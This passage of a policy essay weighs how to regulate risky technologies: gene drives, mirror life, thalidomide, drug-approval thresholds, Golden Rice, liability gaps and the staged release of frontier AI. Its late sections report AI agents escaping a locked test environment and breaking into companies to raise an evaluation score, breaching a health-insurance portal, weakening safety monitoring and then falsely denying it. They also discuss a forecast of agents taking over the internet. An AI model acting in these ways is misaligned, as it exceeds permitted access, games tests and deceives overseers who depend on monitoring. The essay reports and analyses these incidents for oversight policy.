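Deciding where research should stop is harder. A ban on the finished mirror cell would leave the most room for medical research, but it would also let scientists develop almost every part needed to build one. Some researchers would stop earlier, such as before anyone makes a complete mirror version of the ribosome, the machine cells use to build proteins. Others want a mirror ribosome because it could make mirror medicines cheaply.

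Proposed limits still seem to rest mainly on voluntary restraint. In 2025 UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide precautionary moratorium on creating mirror cells, but its recommendations do not bind governments. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) describes scientists still pressing for a ban or heavy restrictions, and RAND calls the policy discussion "emerging". *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reports early work on detection, but detecting an escaped organism would help only if people could then get rid of it.

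### A test of confinement

These cases suggest that, before approving a trial, a regulator could check whether the organisers can keep it within a known area and number of people, whether they would quickly detect an escape or an unexpected harm, and whether they could then end the trial and stop whatever had already spread.

The answers depend on one another, because people have to detect a problem while they can still end it. Suppose a gene drive starts in one village and the number of affected villages doubles every two months. If control teams can clear the mosquitoes from at most 20 villages, officials have less than nine months to notice a problem, agree on a response and complete it. A monitoring programme that reported once a year would be too slow to serve as a safeguard, however accurate it was.

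| Trial | Can it be bounded? | Would people detect a problem? | Can they end it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened bacteria in a sealed laboratory | Yes, with very high probability | Usually | Yes |
| Modified mosquitoes without a drive | Roughly, by distance and generations | Yes, by trapping mosquitoes | Yes, by stopping releases |
| Self-sustaining gene drive | Only in cages, or partly on an island | The spread, yes; ecological harm, perhaps late | Doubtful once it is widespread |
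| Two kilograms of particles in the stratosphere | Yes | Local chemistry only | Yes |
| Particles on a scale that changes the climate | No | Only after years | Yes at first, less safely later |
| Mirror bacteria in a laboratory | Only if containment never fails | Uncertain | Probably not after an escape |

The rows describe particular trials because the same technology can pass in one form and fail in another. When a proposed trial fails, researchers can often remove the part that spreads and test the rest, as they have with antimalarial genes without a gene drive and mirror molecules without a mirror cell. A regulator should generally require that version first. The last column also applies outside biology, since a company cannot recall an AI model's weights once strangers have copied them.

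A technology that fails the test may still be worth using. A self-sustaining drive might save hundreds of thousands of children a year, and a government could reasonably decide that this justified an irreversible step. But before the first release, it should have the evidence and consent it would require for permanent use across the whole region, because it may not be able to make another decision afterward.

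## Who pays for delay and who pays for harm

Delaying a gene drive leaves some children to catch malaria, while releasing a faulty one harms other people. Either loss can fall on people who had no part in the decision. To compare the two fairly, a regulator has to ask how large each loss is, who bears it, whether those people chose the risk, and whether anyone compensates them.

### Thalidomide

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957. It seemed unusually safe because even a large overdose rarely killed anyone. Doctors in dozens of countries gave it to pregnant women for sleeplessness and morning sickness. By the time Grünenthal withdrew it in November 1961, it had injured around 10,000 children before birth. Most had shortened or missing limbs, some had damaged eyes, ears or hearts, and many died as infants.

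The American company Richardson-Merrell asked the FDA to approve thalidomide in September 1960. Under a 1938 law, a company had to submit evidence that a drug was safe, and could start selling it after 60 days unless the agency objected. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application, found the evidence insufficient and kept asking for more, which restarted the 60 days each time. After reports that long-term users were developing nerve damage, she asked whether the drug might also harm a fetus. The company had no good answer and withdrew the application in March 1962.

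The thalidomide case is one of the best arguments for making developers prove safety. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, kept the drug off the US market because the company had not shown it to be safe, even though she did not know that it caused birth defects.

American women took thalidomide even though the FDA had not approved it. The 1938 law let companies send unapproved drugs to doctors for research, with hardly any conditions. Richardson-Merrell sent about 2.5 million tablets to more than 1,000 doctors, who gave them to roughly 20,000 patients, including several hundred pregnant women. Sales staff told doctors they did not have to report results. Many doctors kept no proper records, and many patients did not know the drug was experimental. The FDA eventually counted 17 affected children in the United States, some of whose mothers had obtained the drug abroad.

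Good records would probably have exposed the danger. Thalidomide seems to have damaged at least a fifth of the fetuses exposed during a sensitive period of about two weeks in early pregnancy. If 15 of the American patients took it in those weeks, there was a 96% chance that at least one child would be affected. The injuries were so unusual that two or three among a few hundred births should have alarmed anyone who was counting, but nobody was. The patients therefore ran the risks of an experiment from which almost nobody learned.

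In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that a drug worked as well as that it was safe, and required the FDA to approve it explicitly. Researchers also had to keep records and, with some exceptions, get patients' consent, which directly addressed what had gone wrong in the American "trial". Requiring proof that a drug worked did not directly address those failures, since Kelsey had stopped the sale of thalidomide under the old safety rule.

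### The cost of slower drug approval

American companies introduced an average of 42 medicines with a new active ingredient each year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. In a 1973 paper, the economist Sam Peltzman tried to calculate what the public had gained and lost from the 1962 drug law. He reasoned that if companies had been selling many useless drugs before the law, doctors would have found out and stopped prescribing them, so sales of new drugs would have dropped after a few years. The law should then have made such drops less common, but Peltzman found little sign that it had.

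According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), Peltzman concluded that the law had halved the number of new drugs without reducing the proportion that didn't work. It had also doubled the cost of developing a drug and weakened price competition, which cost consumers $50 million a year. He put the largest loss, from sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented, at a net $300–400 million a year (roughly $3 billion in today's money).

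*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (McGuire, Nelson and Spavins, 1975) is a comment on Peltzman's study, published in the same journal. A basic difficulty with Peltzman's method is that doctors may not discover that a drug is useless, because many patients recover without treatment and doctors can't tell which ones would have. Useless drugs can therefore keep selling for years. The FDA reviewed about 3,400 products approved between 1938 and 1962 and eventually judged about 1,050 of them ineffective.

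The law may also have caused only part of the decline. Chemists may already have made the easier discoveries, and thalidomide had frightened companies and doctors everywhere. Drug research also became less productive in Britain, though the fall was smaller. The 1962 law therefore probably delayed some valuable drugs, but Peltzman's figure for the net loss could be far too high.

*Peltzman Revisited* examines two recent changes. In 2017, Congress renewed the fees that fund reviews of generic drugs. More companies then entered the market, and prices fell. The paper estimates that the benefits to consumers outweighed the loss of some innovation. It also finds that the accelerated approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits.

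The Covid-19 vaccines are weaker evidence for lowering the standard of proof. The main trials of the first two American vaccines together enrolled more than 70,000 people. Much of the time saved came from overlapping the trial phases and making doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Governments paid for many of those doses in advance, so taxpayers bore the risk of waste and the public waited less.

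### How much proof to require for a deadly disease

American drug trials usually allow a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that does nothing. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) ask whether one threshold makes sense for every disease. Approving a useless drug exposes patients to side effects for no benefit, and rejecting a useful one leaves them with the disease. They estimate the relative size of these losses from American data on the burden of disease, then look for the threshold with the lowest expected loss.

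A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose half of the drugs that reach a trial are useful. Let *α* be the chance of approving a useless drug and *β* the chance of rejecting a useful one. If the two mistakes cost *A* and *R*, the expected loss is

½*αA* + ½*βR*

A higher pass mark lowers *α* and raises *β*, as in the earlier example of safety scores. Suppose the average results for useful and useless drugs are *d* standard errors apart, where a standard error is the typical amount by which chance shifts a trial's result. The expected loss is then lowest when the pass mark, in standard errors above the average for useless drugs, is

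*d*/2 + ln(*A*/*R*)/*d*

If both mistakes are equally bad, the logarithm is zero and the pass mark lies halfway between the averages. If rejecting a useful drug is worse, the logarithm is negative and the pass mark falls. The table uses a *d* of 2.8, which is typical of a trial designed to detect 80% of useful drugs at the usual threshold.

| Which mistake is worse? | Best chance of approving a useless drug | Chance of rejecting a useful drug |
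|---|---|---|
| Rejecting a useful drug, by 10 times | 28% | 1% |
| Neither | 8% | 8% |
| Approving a useless drug, by 4.8 times | 2.5% | 20% |
| Approving a useless drug, by 10 times | 1.3% | 28% |

In this example, the usual threshold is therefore right only if approving a useless drug is nearly five times as bad as rejecting a useful one. That is hard to believe for a disease that kills most patients within a year. The 2015 version of *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* put the best threshold at 27.9% for pancreatic cancer. For prostate cancer, which many men live with for years, the best threshold was about 1.2%, so the usual rule was too lenient.

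These figures depend on how many candidate drugs work. If only one in ten did, 72% of the drugs approved under a 28% threshold would be useless, compared with 22% under the usual rule. With the same ten-to-one weighting, the best threshold would drop to about 9%. A looser threshold might also encourage companies to test weaker drugs, and once a drug is on sale, patients have less reason to join a trial in which they might get a placebo.

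Patients could help decide how to weigh the two mistakes. When researchers used the stated preferences of people with heart failure to set the threshold for a hypothetical implant, the result was 3.2%, close to the usual figure. People with AIDS pressed the FDA hard in the late 1980s, when they had a fatal disease and almost no treatment. Unlike most people harmed by delay, they knew it affected them and could organise. In 1992 the agency created accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease on early evidence, such as a change in a blood test, but requires it to confirm the benefit afterwards.

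A company that sells a harmful drug may have to compensate its victims. But when patients die waiting for a good drug, their families generally cannot sue the regulator for approving it too late, so deaths caused by delay usually create no financial liability for anyone.

### Golden Rice and the children who went without it

Golden Rice carries added genes that make the grain produce beta carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (Wesseler and Zilberman, 2014) reports that more than 125 million children under five don't get enough of the vitamin. Between 250,000 and 500,000 go blind each year, and more than half of those die within a year of losing their sight.

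Wesseler and Zilberman estimated what India lost by not introducing Golden Rice in 2002. They used the pessimistic case from an earlier study, in which the rice would prevent about 9% of the harm from vitamin A deficiency and save about 204,000 years of healthy life annually. In that case, India lost about 2 million healthy years over a ten-year delay, or 1.4 million after discounting later years at 3%. At $500 per healthy year, a very low value, the delay cost $707 million.

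They then asked how large a danger the government must have feared for waiting to be worthwhile. In their model, introducing the rice at once is worth its net benefit *V* minus *G*, the perceived cost of the danger. If the government waits, it takes ten years on average to find out whether the danger is real, and there is an even chance that it is not. Waiting is then worth about 0.39*V*, because the benefit comes late and has only a 50% chance of coming at all. The government should therefore wait only if *G* is more than 0.61*V*. With *V* at $2.76 billion, *G* had to be at least $1.7 billion, or about $199 million a year over the decade.

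The model applies Arrow and Fisher's option-value argument to a case with irreversible losses on both sides. About three-quarters of the benefits in the model are irreversible because they come from preventing deaths and permanent blindness. The model also explains why opponents might raise new doubts just before a decision. If the government expects an answer within one year instead of ten, a fear worth 0.51*V* is enough to justify waiting.

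All of this rests on the claim that farmers could have planted the rice in 2002, which the anthropologist Glenn Stone and the rice researcher Dominic Glover call "silly" in The Conversation's *The Philippines has rated Golden Rice safe*. The prototype announced in 2000 contained far too little beta carotene, and scientists did not have a much better version until 2005. Breeders then chose a plant in which the new genes had disrupted other genes and lowered the yield, so they had to start again with another plant. In 2015 the best varieties still produced less than ordinary rice, according to The Ecologist's *Golden rice*.

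Activists destroyed a Golden Rice test plot in the Philippines in 2013, but it was one of many. Stone points out in Washington University in St. Louis' *Genetically modified Golden Rice falls short on lifesaving promises* that nobody had yet applied for approval there in 2016. Stone and Glover also question how much the rice would help, because the body needs fat to absorb beta carotene and badly nourished children eat little fat. Meanwhile, the Philippines had halved childhood vitamin A deficiency with ordinary nutrition programmes.

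Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, reply that they took the 2002 date from experienced breeders, and that regulation itself slowed the breeding. Regulators approve each insertion of new genes separately, so developing many at once would have been very expensive. The breeders therefore focused on one and lost years when it failed.

Both accounts can be partly true, but the reply does not justify the original number. Showing how much delay regulation caused requires estimating when the rice would have been ready under lighter rules. If that was 2012, regulation caused none of India's losses in the decade that Wesseler and Zilberman measured. The $1.7 billion also measures the government's fears only if the government had a crop to refuse. Their work is better used to estimate the losses from delay once a crop is ready. In the pessimistic case, India loses about 200,000 healthy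 years of life for each further year of delay, provided the rice works as well in hungry children as the earlier study assumed.

The argument about readiness matters less for recent events in the Philippines. In July 2021 the country became the first to approve Golden Rice for commercial planting. In April 2024 its Court of Appeals revoked the permit in a case that Greenpeace and a farmers' group had brought. The journalist Jane Bautista reported that the court cited a lack of "full scientific certainty" about the crop's effects. The Philippine Rice Research Institute then asked the Supreme Court to overturn the decision.

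The ruling resembles the strictest versions of the precautionary principle. The poor families whose children might have benefited did not choose the delay, and nobody will compensate them if the court was mistaken. The country has not rejected all modified rice, though. *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026), from ISAAA, a group that promotes crop biotechnology, reports that in April 2026 regulators approved a variety high in iron and zinc.

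### Europe's long restriction of modified crops

The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops between 1998 and 2004 and has allowed very few since. Farmers there grow only one, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. In 2018 the EU's highest court decided that the rules for genetically modified crops also covered plants made with newer gene-editing methods, even when ordinary breeding could have produced the same change.

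European shoppers noticed little loss from the restrictions on genetically modified crops, because they had plenty of other food and European farms kept importing modified soya for animal feed. Some of the burden of these restrictions, which richer consumers had wanted, fell on people in Zambia, a poor country. During a food shortage in 2002, Zambia refused American maize that might contain modified grain, partly because officials feared that it would get into local farming and put exports to Europe at risk.

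On 17 June 2026 the European Parliament adopted rules that divide gene-edited plants into two groups, as it announced in *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026). Plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced will count as conventional once officials confirm that they qualify. Plants with more complex changes will still need a risk assessment and authorisation. The rules will apply two years after they enter into force, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*.

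The lighter treatment does not cover plants engineered to tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides. Organic farmers will not be able to use the simplified route, and there is still no European pathway for gene-edited farm animals or microorganisms, as Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti explain in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*. The reform is a sensible correction, because a plant's risks depend more on its traits than on how a breeder produced them. But it came eight years after the court ruling, which suggests that a mistaken restriction may end slowly when the people who lose from it are scattered and mostly unaware of it.

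### Why liability can leave victims with nothing

Unlike people harmed by delay, people harmed by a product have someone to sue, but their lawsuit can fail even when the product was dangerous and the company was careless.

Companies have less financial reason to prevent harm that will appear decades later. If a product will cause $100 million of injuries in 30 years, a company that discounts future costs at 7% a year will treat that as a cost of about $13 million today, or about $6.6 million if it has only an even chance of still existing then. Legal time limits may also expire before the victims fall ill. When asbestos victims finally sued in large numbers, many manufacturers went bankrupt, and the trust that took over Johns-Manville's claims has for decades paid only about 5% to 10% of their value.

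A second difficulty is proving the cause. In the earlier example, a product raised a disease from 100 cases to 120 per 100,000 people, and nobody could tell which 20 patients it had harmed. If each case causes a loss of $600,000, the product has done $12 million of harm. But a court that requires each patient to show that the product probably caused their illness will reject every claim, and the company will pay nothing. If the product had raised the number to 210, each patient could show a 52% chance that it caused their illness, and the company might have to pay all 210 patients a total of $126 million for $66 million of harm.

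Courts could instead award every patient a share of their damages equal to the probability that the company caused their illness. In the first case, 120 patients would receive $100,000 each, for a total of $12 million. The company would pay for exactly the harm it did, though 100 of the patients would receive money for an illness it had not caused. A California court took a related step in 1980 in a case about DES, a drug that had caused cancer in daughters of women who took it during pregnancy. The daughters often could not find out which company had made their mothers' pills, so the court let them recover damages from each manufacturer in proportion to its share of the market.

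### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play characters. Several families have sued it, saying their children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using it. On 12 October 2026 its owner, Character Technologies, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while a court oversees its debts and assets. The company's chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

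Character.AI told the bankruptcy court that its business had been costly to develop, and that high costs and possible liabilities had left it short of cash, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that it owed more than $50 million. Disney had agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to the company's intellectual property. The company said it would keep operating while it tried to sell the business.

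A bankruptcy filing normally pauses lawsuits against the company. Lenders with a claim on particular assets are paid first, followed by the costs of the bankruptcy and some wages and taxes. Injured people usually share what remains with suppliers and other ordinary creditors. Suppose $50 million is available and higher-ranking claims take $15 million. If ordinary creditors are owed $40 million and injured families are owed $100 million, the remaining $35 million would cover a quarter of each claim.

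The families may also get money from an insurer if the company had a policy that covers these injuries. They can pursue other defendants too, and several suits named Google and the company's founders. Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle a number of the cases on undisclosed terms. Any part of a settlement that Character.AI had not paid by October would probably become another claim in the bankruptcy. Nobody outside the case can yet say what the remaining claimants will get.

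A buyer in a bankruptcy sale can usually take the business without its old debts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), a group of state attorneys general told the court two days after the filing that any sale must deal with "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues", and reserved the states' right to object. Such conditions can protect future users, but they do not add money for people harmed before the sale.

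Character.AI's history also shows how money can leave a firm before claims arrive. In August 2024 Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion to license the company's technology and hired its founders, and much of the money went to shareholders. A widely reported suit over a 14-year-old's death followed that October. Even a small part of the payment, if set aside for later claims, could have covered far more than the company can now.

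The lawsuits probably influenced the company while it was solvent. In November 2025, it stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended conversations with its characters. Liability can therefore improve a product for later users without compensating earlier ones.

### Ways to make sure that someone can pay

Regulators can require companies to show, before a trial begins, that they can pay for harm. California, for example, has made companies that test driverless cars show that they can pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or their own funds. The pedestrian whom a Cruise car dragged reportedly received between $8 million and $12 million. Cruise's owner, General Motors, could afford that, but a small start-up might not have been able to.

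An insurer has its own money at risk, so it may inspect the product and charge a careful company less. But insurers set prices from past claims, and a new technology has none, so they may refuse to cover it or exclude the harms that worry people most. Some policies also cover only claims made while the policy is in force. A regulator worried about harms that take years to appear should instead insist on policies that cover any injury that happened during the policy's term, even if the victim sues 20 years later.

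With a bond, the company sets money aside and gets it back if nothing goes wrong. Suppose an AI prescribing trial has 1,000 patients, and the worst plausible result is ten serious injuries costing $1 million each. A $10 million bond would cover them. If the company could otherwise earn 8% on the money, the bond would cost it $800,000 a year, or $800 per patient. A large company could easily afford this, but a start-up might have to give up the trial. Keeping the bond in place for decades to cover delayed harm would cost much more.

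A compensation fund can pay injured people without requiring them to win a lawsuit. The American vaccine programme, created in 1986 after lawsuits had driven manufacturers out of the market, pays claims from a tax of 75 cents on most doses. For listed injuries that appear within a set time after vaccination, it presumes that the vaccine was the cause. This arrangement suits a product that helps millions of people and seriously injures a few, because those who benefit pay to compensate those who are hurt. The disadvantage is that a careful manufacturer pays the same tax as a careless one.

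A compensation fund set up after a disaster may run short. Grünenthal paid 100 million Deutschmarks into a German foundation for thalidomide victims under a settlement reached in 1970, nine years after it withdrew the drug. That money had run out by 1997, and German taxpayers have since covered most of the payments.

Consent lets people choose whether to take a risk, but it doesn't compensate them if they are injured. American rules forbid researchers from asking volunteers to sign away their right to sue for negligence. When nobody was negligent, the rules generally require only that researchers tell volunteers in advance whether compensation for injuries is available. EU law requires member states to have a system for compensating people injured in drug trials. Consent also does nothing for people outside the trial, such as pedestrians or children not yet born.

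| Remedy | If the company goes bankrupt | If harm appears decades later | If nobody can prove the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | Victims share what is left | Often fails | Usually fails |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurer pays, up to a limit | Pays if the policy covers the year of injury | Usually fails |
| Bond | Pays, up to its value | Pays only if the regulator still holds it | Depends on its terms |
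| Compensation fund | Pays while it has money | Can pay if it stays open | Can pay under fixed criteria |
| Consent | No payment | No payment | No payment |

The EU AI Act rightly keeps firms in a sandbox liable to others, so a regulator cannot give away an injured person's rights to help a firm experiment. But the Act does not require these firms to carry insurance or post a bond, so a firm that is liable may be unable to pay. The injured person also still has to prove the claim. New EU product liability rules, due to apply from 9 December 2026, should help by treating software as a product and making the cause easier to prove in technically complex cases. They also allow up to 25 years to claim for some injuries that are slow to appear. It is less clear how far they will cover a prototype still being tested that has never gone on sale.

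An authority could close much of this gap by requiring proof of insurance to enter a sandbox. Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance for its prescribing system in Utah, so at least one insurer has been willing to cover AI prescribing.

### When the total is positive but some people lose

A technology can do more good than harm and still leave a group of people worse off. Suppose 100,000 patients use an AI prescribing system. It saves 90,000 of them time and money worth $100 each. The other 10,000 have failing kidneys, which the system often overlooks, and the harm to them averages $400 per person. The gains total $9 million and the losses $4 million, so patients are $50 better off on average, and someone who saw only that average would judge the system a success.

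Economists sometimes approve such a policy because the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, a test named after Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks. Here, a charge of $45 on each of the 90,000 would be enough. But a policy can pass this test even if the winners never pay, and then patients with failing kidneys bear the harm for everyone else's convenience.

Keeping those patients out of the program would raise the total gain from $5 million to $9 million. The state can exclude them only if it records results separately for each group and has enough patients in each to notice a difference, which a trial of 250 people would rarely provide. When harms spread to everyone, such as damage from a gene drive, the regulator cannot exclude the people who lose, so the plan has to include compensation from the start.

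Delay also hurts some people more than others. A rich patient can fly to a country where a drug is already on sale, and a family with a varied diet does not need vitamin A from its rice. People with the fewest alternatives often lose the most from a mistaken ban, and they may also have the least protection from a faulty product. A regulator could reduce both problems by offering trial places first to people with no good alternative, provided they can refuse, an insurer covers the trial, and they can keep receiving the treatment after the trial if it works.

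## General-purpose AI: staged release, pauses and bans

A driverless taxi carries passengers and Doctronic's system renews prescriptions, so a regulator knows roughly what to measure in a trial of either. A general-purpose AI model is harder to test because people use it for almost anything. The same model might write software for a bank, tutor a child and answer a stranger's questions about chemistry, and its developer can't predict most of what users will ask.

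If a developer watches a model carry out 10,000 tasks and sees no dangerous action, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, by the rule of three. At that rate, a model given 100 million tasks a day would take 30,000 dangerous actions a day. This upper limit holds only if the test tasks resemble what people later ask for, which is hard to ensure because testers cannot sample uses that nobody has thought of yet.

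The evidence also goes out of date, because developers replace their leading models every few months and a new version may have abilities the tested one lacked. Use can spread before a slow harm appears. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and by one widely cited estimate it had 100 million users about two months later.

Prohibition has a similar difficulty. A government that bans a model blocks its use for tutoring as well as for cyberattacks. If the government bans only its use for cyberattacks, which are already illegal, it relies on the developer's safeguards to stop the model from helping with them.

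In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) advised the state on "frontier" models, the most capable available. They thought lawmakers should not rely only on harms already observed, because some harms might be irreversible. Simulations, historical comparisons and adversarial testing, in which experts try to make a model misbehave, could provide earlier evidence. They also recommended a system for reporting harm after release, because no safety policy will prevent every harm.

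### Hosted models and published weights

Whether a developer can undo a release depends mainly on who holds the model's weights, the billions of numbers it learns in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. If the weights stay on the developer's servers, the developer can cut off a user, remove an ability or shut down the whole service.

A developer that publishes the weights gives up this control. Anyone can copy the files, run them on their own machines and retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Weights shared with only a few trusted people can also leak. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download.

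There are good reasons to publish weights anyway. Outside researchers can examine the model directly, a hospital can use it without sending patient records to another company, and no single firm can switch it off. In the summer of 2026, an industry letter defended open models, but Anthropic did not sign it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that people could misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, but said the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" (Willison, 2026).

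Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, so it makes sense as the last stage of a release, after a hosted version has been in wide use for perhaps a year. The delay would protect people only until someone else published an equally capable model. The best open models, which are Chinese, are some months behind the leading American ones, so a year's delay might achieve little unless several countries agreed to it.

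### From GPT-2 to limited partners

OpenAI tried a staged release in 2019. In February it announced GPT-2, a model that could continue a passage of text fairly convincingly, but withheld the full version because people might use it to produce fake news and spam. It published a small version first, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. Between stages it worked with outside researchers on ways to detect machine-written text, and it reported no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI could have stopped before any of these steps, but it could not have withdrawn a model after publishing it. It also had less time than the schedule suggests, because two researchers published their own full-size copy in August.

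Developers now usually keep a model's weights private and widen access to the model in stages. They test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, then offer it to selected partners, and later to customers and the public. By November 2026 Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better misuse classifiers, which are programs that look for dangerous requests and answers (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Release therefore depends on a result, but the company both sets the condition and judges whether it has met it.

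A law that applied only from the day of public release would not cover a model's earlier use inside the company, where staff often use it before any outsider does. Unlike a new drug, a new AI model may help develop its successor, by writing code and running experiments. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) reports that many people who work at OpenAI and Anthropic think the strongest models their companies use internally are now too dangerous to release.

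The U.S. government's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier systems, which supports an executive order of 2 June 2026, is confidential. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocates asked President Trump to publish it. They have a good case, because the public can't judge whether a review was strict without knowing what a model had to pass.

### Agents that left their tests

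Staging assumes that a system under test affects only the people and computers in the test, but on 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, had left a locked test environment and reached the open internet. They then broke into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced the company to pause its model training.

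Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, acknowledges that the OpenAI incident hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. But he worries that a more capable group of agents with similar aims could do catastrophic damage, and might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. This is a forecast by the head of a rival company, and nobody can test it safely. However, Amodei says that similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, so the problem is not unique to OpenAI.

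In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government did not learn of this until September. That delay of about three months was longer than the 11 days California's officials waited for Cruise's crash video. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

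By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, Fortune reported. Later that month the company described two more, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News. Those two cases are especially worrying for staged trials, because a developer would need the monitoring to notice an escape.

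We cannot calculate how often OpenAI's agents misbehave from these nineteen cases. If the agents had carried out 100 million tasks over the same period, the reported rate would be fewer than one case in five million, but the list includes only cases that the company noticed and disclosed. The cases do show that a locked test environment can fail to contain an agent. OpenAI could still shut its agents down because they ran on computers it controlled. If an agent copied a model's weights to somebody else's computers, the company might not be able to shut that copy down. A developer should therefore treat any escape as a reason to halt at the present stage, even if it hurt nobody, much as California acted on Waymo's near misses on freeways.

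### A prohibition on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that would far outperform people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last at least until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". In the institute's polling, 64% of Americans agreed with this approach, while 5% supported the status quo.

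Supporters of a halt think developers are not on track to make a superintelligent system reliably serve human interests. A model's behaviour emerges from training, so engineers can't simply find and correct a faulty line of code when something goes wrong. If a superintelligent system's aims conflicted with people's, there might be no chance to try again. Taleb and colleagues proposed a ban for this kind of loss.

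This ban would hinder learning less than most bans would. Researchers could keep studying weaker models, as biologists can study mirror proteins without making a mirror bacterium, and the results might eventually persuade scientists that it was safe to continue. People could also keep using existing AI. They would lose the benefits that only superintelligence could provide, perhaps including cures, and nobody knows how large those benefits are.

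The statement is much less clear about how the ban would work. It names no one to judge whether scientists agree, and evidence from weaker models might not apply to a stronger one. Nobody can be sure in advance which training run would produce superintelligence, so a government would have to use a substitute, such as the amount of computing used in training. Bommasani and colleagues call such thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and advise lawmakers to make them easy to change. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, then after two years a fixed cap would allow a model that would need nine times the cap today.

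### Proposals to pace development

An earlier paper, *Coordinated Pausing*, proposed a narrower trigger. If a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause some of its work, tell the other developers, and wait for them to pause similar work. They would all resume once they had met agreed safety thresholds. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought laboratories should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But developers would have a strong reason not to look very hard for dangerous capabilities, because finding them would mean pausing some of their work.

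The employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July 2026 asked only that the U.S. government support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, had signed by the next day, according to Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The letter would not itself slow anything down, and its signers could disagree about whether a slowdown was necessary yet while still wanting governments to be able to arrange one.

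Amodei went further on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) asks Congress to slow AI development down, but calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because of AI's benefits and the danger that authoritarian states would build it first. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that under the plan, companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and government agencies or licensed outside testers would examine the model. Evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as an employee. The government could block a model's release, internal use or training if it posed an unacceptable risk.

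Amodei also wants a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a much more capable model to improve later ones. The company could presumably keep using its older model during the wait. Suppose it would need 180 days to build the next model using only the older one. The table shows how long the work would take if the company switched to the new model after the wait.

| Speed of the new model's work | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
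|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast | 90 days | 97 days | 120 days | 135 days |
| Ten times as fast | 18 days | 31 days | 72 days | 99 days |

The wait has its largest effect when the new model is far better than the old one, which is also when people most need time to examine it. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, and The Straits Times links the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. In the table's first row, a 14-day wait would delay the next model by only a week.

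A waiting period ends even if nobody has found out whether the model is safe. Stopping an unsafe model would therefore depend on the government's power to block it, so the standard for using that power matters a great deal. Under a draft bill from Anthropic that leaked in October, the government could have blocked a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The government would also have had to convince a court that the catastrophe was imminent, The Next Web reported. Imminence is hard to prove for a model nobody has used yet. The "unacceptable risk" standard in Amodei's November essay is looser and would be easier to apply early.

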